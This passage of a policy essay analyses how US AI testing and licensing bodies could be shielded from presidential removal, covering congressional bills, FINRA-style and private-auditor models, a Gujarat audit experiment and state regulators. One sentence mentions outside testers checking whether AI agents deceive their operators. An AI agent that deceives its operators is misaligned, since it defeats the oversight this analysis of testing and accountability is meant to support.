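The GAO, which audits for Congress, is probably the safest template for a protected testing institute. Its head serves for fifteen years, and only Congress can end the term early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing one of a few listed causes. Congress once let the head of GAO determine automatic budget cuts, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), ruling that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

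An AI institute like this could test models, publish its findings and testify to Congress. If it found that a new model gave users effective help with making a pathogen and the developer released it anyway, the institute could only warn people. The developer might also stop submitting models after one bad report, which would give the institute a reason to be lenient. An institute without the power to block releases could therefore be independent of the White House but still depend on developers' cooperation.

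Congress could have federal agencies and courts act on the institute's findings. Agencies could refuse to buy a model without a report, and courts could treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. But if a statute automatically banned every model that failed the institute's tests, the institute would in effect decide what companies may sell, and its head would probably lose protection from removal.

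The testing bodies now proposed in Congress would be neither independent nor able to block AI systems. The federal government's existing tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. A House Science Committee bill (2026) would establish a similar centre by law under the Commerce Secretary. Under another House draft, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the secretary would appoint CAISI's director and the centre's guidelines would be voluntary.

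### Proposals for a licensing body

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an "independent oversight body" license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would make a licence depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. The senators did not specify who would lead it, how long its leaders would serve or who could dismiss them.

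Wilf-Townsend notes that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year, and concludes that *Slaughter* has ruled it out. That is true of the regulator's independence, but the framework's other protections could survive, including strict conflict-of-interest rules for staff and enforcement by state attorneys general, whom the President cannot fire.

Hawley and Blumenthal had moved away from an independent body before the ruling. Their 2025 Senate bill would create an evaluation programme inside the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have put a safety review office in the Commerce Department. The President can fire the secretary of either department.

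*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) is the most direct proposal for a commission since the ruling. Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Obama, suggests five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more and has more perspectives. The commission could write rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. In some cases it might have to consult the defence and state secretaries and the White House budget director. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license anything, and does not discuss terms or a party-balance rule.

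Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. The President might instead publicly agree to respect "for cause" protection for its members. Nobody could enforce the agreement, but Sunstein thinks it could still be important.

The FAA's history gives this some support. Three of its administrators stayed for about a year or longer after the presidency changed party, although the President could have fired them. But aviation safety is less partisan than AI is likely to be. The promise would also bind only the President who made it, and if that President made it to win votes for the bill, he or she would have less reason to keep it once the bill became law.

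A formal regulation might work slightly better. In 1973, a Justice Department regulation protected Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties". President Nixon had him fired anyway, and a federal judge ruled the firing illegal because the regulation was still in force. The department could have revoked it first, so the regulation only required a public step before the dismissal. Courts might not enforce a similar rule for AI commissioners, who would be principal officers, but having to revoke it would give Congress and the press some warning.

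### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a cabinet-level agency in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the act would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced AI development until the agency has rules and a review process. An expert advisory board would give the agency independent scientific advice. The summary does not mention how the agency's head would be appointed or removed, but cabinet secretaries normally need Senate confirmation and serve at the President's pleasure.

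The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individual systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

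This default protects the public from a President who leaves the department empty, because the pause would continue. It offers much less protection against a President who wants the pause to end. That President could quickly fill the posts with friendly officials, who could write permissive rules. The advisory board could object, but it would have no vote.

The ban covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this. Criminal penalties run up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. If the law already prohibits what every leading developer does, officials have to choose whom to prosecute. A President who can fire those officials could threaten any developer with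 prosecution without misapplying the law. A narrower definition would reduce that power more than a different leadership structure would.

In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and hoped some Republicans might support it. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. A ban without an approval system would not need a commission, but someone would still have to judge whether a developer's research had violated it. If federal prosecutors made that judgment, they would answer to an Attorney General whom the President can dismiss.

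### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's plans

The most developed House plan relies on disclosure and outside audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when they release it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The US Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted into the system.

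The FRONTIER Act would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of its implementing office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the bill's definitions creates this job. The line provides only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, with no set term, Senate vote or limit on dismissal. Yet the Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, define which changes to a model count as substantial and license the auditors.

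This makes the Under Secretary even easier to replace than the head of the CFPB. The Commerce Secretary could fire the Under Secretary and appoint a permanent successor the same day, without an acting period or a nomination. The same line might also allow some protection from removal. Because a department head makes the appointment, a removal clause could rely on *Perkins* and would have a better chance in court than one for an FTC commissioner. The secretary would need to keep the power to overrule the Under Secretary, but would have to use it openly.

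The House was slow to act on AI even before the elections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the bills' sponsors will have to start again under new committee chairs.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is a likely chair. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her October plan. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside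 testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

Cantwell has not decided who would enforce the standards. That choice affects the risk of political capture more than the choice of who runs the tests, because a President can tell an enforcement official to ignore a test result even without the power to change it.

### A FINRA for AI

Other proposals would have the AI industry regulate itself under government supervision. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American securities brokers. Brokers must join and fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission can approve or reject its rules and review its penalties.

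*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Dave McCormick and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters of such a regulator. Developers would submit frontier models to it for examination before release and monitoring afterwards.

FINRA's officers and directors have, on paper, a protection from removal that AI commissioners can no longer have. Federal law lets the SEC remove them only after a hearing, for failings such as wilful lawbreaking or abuse of authority. If the same rule covered an AI body, a President could not fire its leaders directly, but could fire the heads of the agency supervising it and tell their replacements to overrule it.

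Morgan, a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law but the people who run it are not appointed in the ways the Constitution allows for officers. The foundation has made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, a case about FINRA.

The Supreme Court has not gone that far. In 2025 it upheld a telephone-subsidy programme in which a private company helps calculate what carriers must pay, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. But in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Private bodies can apparently help a regulator, but courts are suspicious of private decisions that take effect before a public official has reviewed them.

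This removes much of the appeal of using an industry body for AI approvals. If the body could keep a model off the market by itself, the developer would have a good constitutional case against the refusal. If a federal agency had to confirm every refusal, the law would be safer from such a challenge, but officials whom the President can fire would make the final decision.

Industry capture is also a bigger risk in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body might depend on five or six developers for its money and much of its expertise, and each would gain if a rival's approval were delayed. The developers could also agree to treat one another leniently.

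### Private auditors

Wilf-Townsend would keep a federal agency in charge but let independent private auditors do most of the routine assessment. The older arguments for this are that private firms can pay scarce experts more than the civil service does and can change their methods faster than an agency can write rules. Wilf-Townsend adds that auditors could be insulated from politics, since long licences or contracts would limit how often politicians could intervene, and a law could require a formal process before the government ended one. Auditors could also help the public judge claims like the Commerce Department's in June, when the government did not disclose its evidence and outsiders otherwise had only Anthropic's self-interested reply.

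In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman calls the ruling an opportunity. He thinks Congress should stop trying to insulate political decisions and "insulate the facts instead". Accredited private testers would measure what models can do and report to CAISI, and elected or accountable officials would decide how much risk to accept. Freedman says the testers would not be using government power because they would only measure.

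Freedman has a stake in this as chief executive and co-founder of Fathom, a nonprofit that develops and promotes AI governance policies of this kind. Still, the split between measurement and decision is sensible, and it should help with the constitutional objection to FINRA, provided that a tester's finding doesn't automatically block a model.

Accreditation is the weak point. Freedman writes that a tester will lose its accreditation if it loses its independence, but somebody has to decide when that has happened. If CAISI decides, its leaders, who answer to the President through the Commerce Secretary, could drop a tester whose results embarrassed the White House by claiming the tester was biased. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have similar power over auditors' licences. Wilf-Townsend's formal process for ending a contract would help, especially if a court could review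 the decision before it took effect.

Good measurements also don't guarantee that officials will act on them. Lutnick ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for a consensus among testers, and a future President could just as easily ignore a finding of danger. Freedman answers that Congress, the states and the public could use the same findings, but this works only if the auditors are allowed to publish them.

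### What happened to auditors in Gujarat

Auditors whom the President cannot fire may still depend on the companies they audit. Wilf-Townsend mentions the credit rating agencies whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

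Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants under the new rules reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. But it is strong evidence against letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Congress could have a public office assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. A lottery would also make it harder for the President's appointees to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

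The rest of Gujarat's audit scheme would be harder to copy for AI. A technician can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent testers may disagree about whether a model's help with a pathogen is serious. With only a few qualified firms, a lottery would have few auditors to choose from, and their staff might hope for jobs at the developers. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave owners a reason to care what an honest auditor found. AI audits would need an authority with comparable power to act on them, and at the federal level the President would control that authority.

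### State regulators

Article II of the US Constitution governs only the federal executive, so a state can create an AI commission whose members the governor cannot fire, if the state's own constitution permits. Most states already divide executive power by electing an attorney general separately from the governor.

Another model is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-member board. The state's attorney general, the Senate's rules committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one member each. Members may serve up to eight years in a row, but whoever appointed them can dismiss them at any time.

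This board's members have no removal protection, but no single politician can dismiss a majority of them. A governor who wanted a particular decision would need the support of at least one member chosen by someone else. State law also forbids members to take instructions, in wording close to that of the EU's data protection rules. Congress could not copy this arrangement for a federal approval authority, because *Buckley v. Valeo* prevents congressional leaders from appointing people who execute the law.

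California's privacy board does not approve frontier models, and the states' new AI laws do not require such approval. New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The governor appoints the department's head, so the office resembles a federal agency under a single administrator, but the separately elected attorney general can sue developers that break the law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut set up a pilot programme for state-approved private verifiers. California's governor signed an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

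A state authority would probably lack access to classified information about threats, and it would have to compete with developers for testers on a state budget. A governor might also protect a developer that employs thousands of people in the state. If a state refused to approve a model, the developer could still offer it elsewhere, though losing customers in California or New York might cost it enough to change its plans.

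The more immediate threat is that Congress could override the states. A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act would displace California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, along with the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

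There is a good case for one national standard, since a developer cannot easily satisfy several sets of tests for the same model. But the FRONTIER Act would replace laws that state officials enforce with rules written by an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary can fire. Letting state attorneys general collect the federal penalties partly offsets this. They could sue a developer the White House wanted to protect, but they could not make the Under Secretary write a strict rule.

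### Who can be dismissed, and what happens to pending approvals

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can dismiss them, and how fast | What happens to pending approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley oversight body | Not specified | The President, the same day | Not specified |
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, if it licenses models | The President, the same day, despite any promise | Not specified |
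| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Probably a cabinet secretary | The President, the same day | Models wait for approval |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary, who licenses auditors | The Commerce Secretary, the same day | None, because developers report instead of seeking approval |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The industry body, under a federal agency | The agency, after a hearing; the President can fire the agency's heads the same day | The body can continue, but the agency can overrule it |
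| Private auditors | Auditors assess models, and officials decide | Officials can end a contract or licence as fast as the law allows | Assessments can continue, but decisions wait for officials |
| State board like California's | Members chosen by several politicians | Each politician can dismiss their own appointees, the same day | Remaining members can vote if they have a quorum |

Few of these proposals deal with applications that are still under review when the President fires the authority's head. A statute could let the staff finish their evaluation and publish it on schedule, so that the new head would receive it complete. It could also bar a new head from reopening an approval without new evidence, so that a President could not reverse recent decisions through a single dismissal.

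Making a model wait until the authority decides, however long that takes, is the safest default for the public, but it is open to legal challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They expect courts to allow an approval system even if it restricts some speech, because regular procedures protect the developer. Courts would examine those procedures closely. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to block a film. If courts applied that rule to frontier models, a law that blocked every release for a year because the authority lacked a quorum would be hard to defend.

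Congress could set a deadline for the authority's decision and keep the model off the market for a few weeks after it passed. During those weeks, the authority or a state attorney general could ask a court to extend the ban. This would let someone outside the President's control act if the authority did not. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to an approval, which would determine how much a new head of the authority could undo.

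### Tying the power to independence

Courts that strike down a removal clause usually leave the agency's powers in place, as happened with the CFPB. Congress could instead provide that the power to license AI models ends if a court strikes down the removal protection of the officials who exercise it. In 2020 Justice Kavanaugh, writing for three justices, said courts should follow such a provision.

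Congress has used a fallback like this before. Under the law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar*, if a court rejected GAO's role in the automatic budget cuts, a committee of Congress would receive the figures and the cuts would need an ordinary vote. The Supreme Court applied that fallback instead of striking down the limits on removing the head of GAO.

The main argument for a clause like this is that it would keep the President from gaining a power Congress had meant for an independent body. Congress would find it hard to take the power back later, because the President could veto the repeal. The clause could also discourage dismissals, because a President who wanted to use licensing to help a donor would know that firing a commissioner might start a lawsuit that ended the licensing.

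A President who dislikes AI regulation would have the opposite incentive, because firing one commissioner and winning the lawsuit would abolish the system without a vote in Congress. A developer that was refused a license could get the same result by suing, and after *Slaughter* it would almost certainly win. A statute that combined an FTC-style removal clause with an automatic end to licensing would probably lose its licensing system within a few years, after developers and the government had spent heavily on building it.

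Congress could keep some regulation in place in case a court strikes down the removal clause. The authority could keep its licensing power but need votes from both parties to approve a model, or it could keep testing models while a separate law made developers liable for harms the authority had warned them about. Congress could also provide that any state AI laws it had displaced would come back into force. Developers that preferred one national regulator would then have a reason not to challenge the removal clause. If a court struck it down anyway, state officials, whom the President cannot dismiss, would again have a role.
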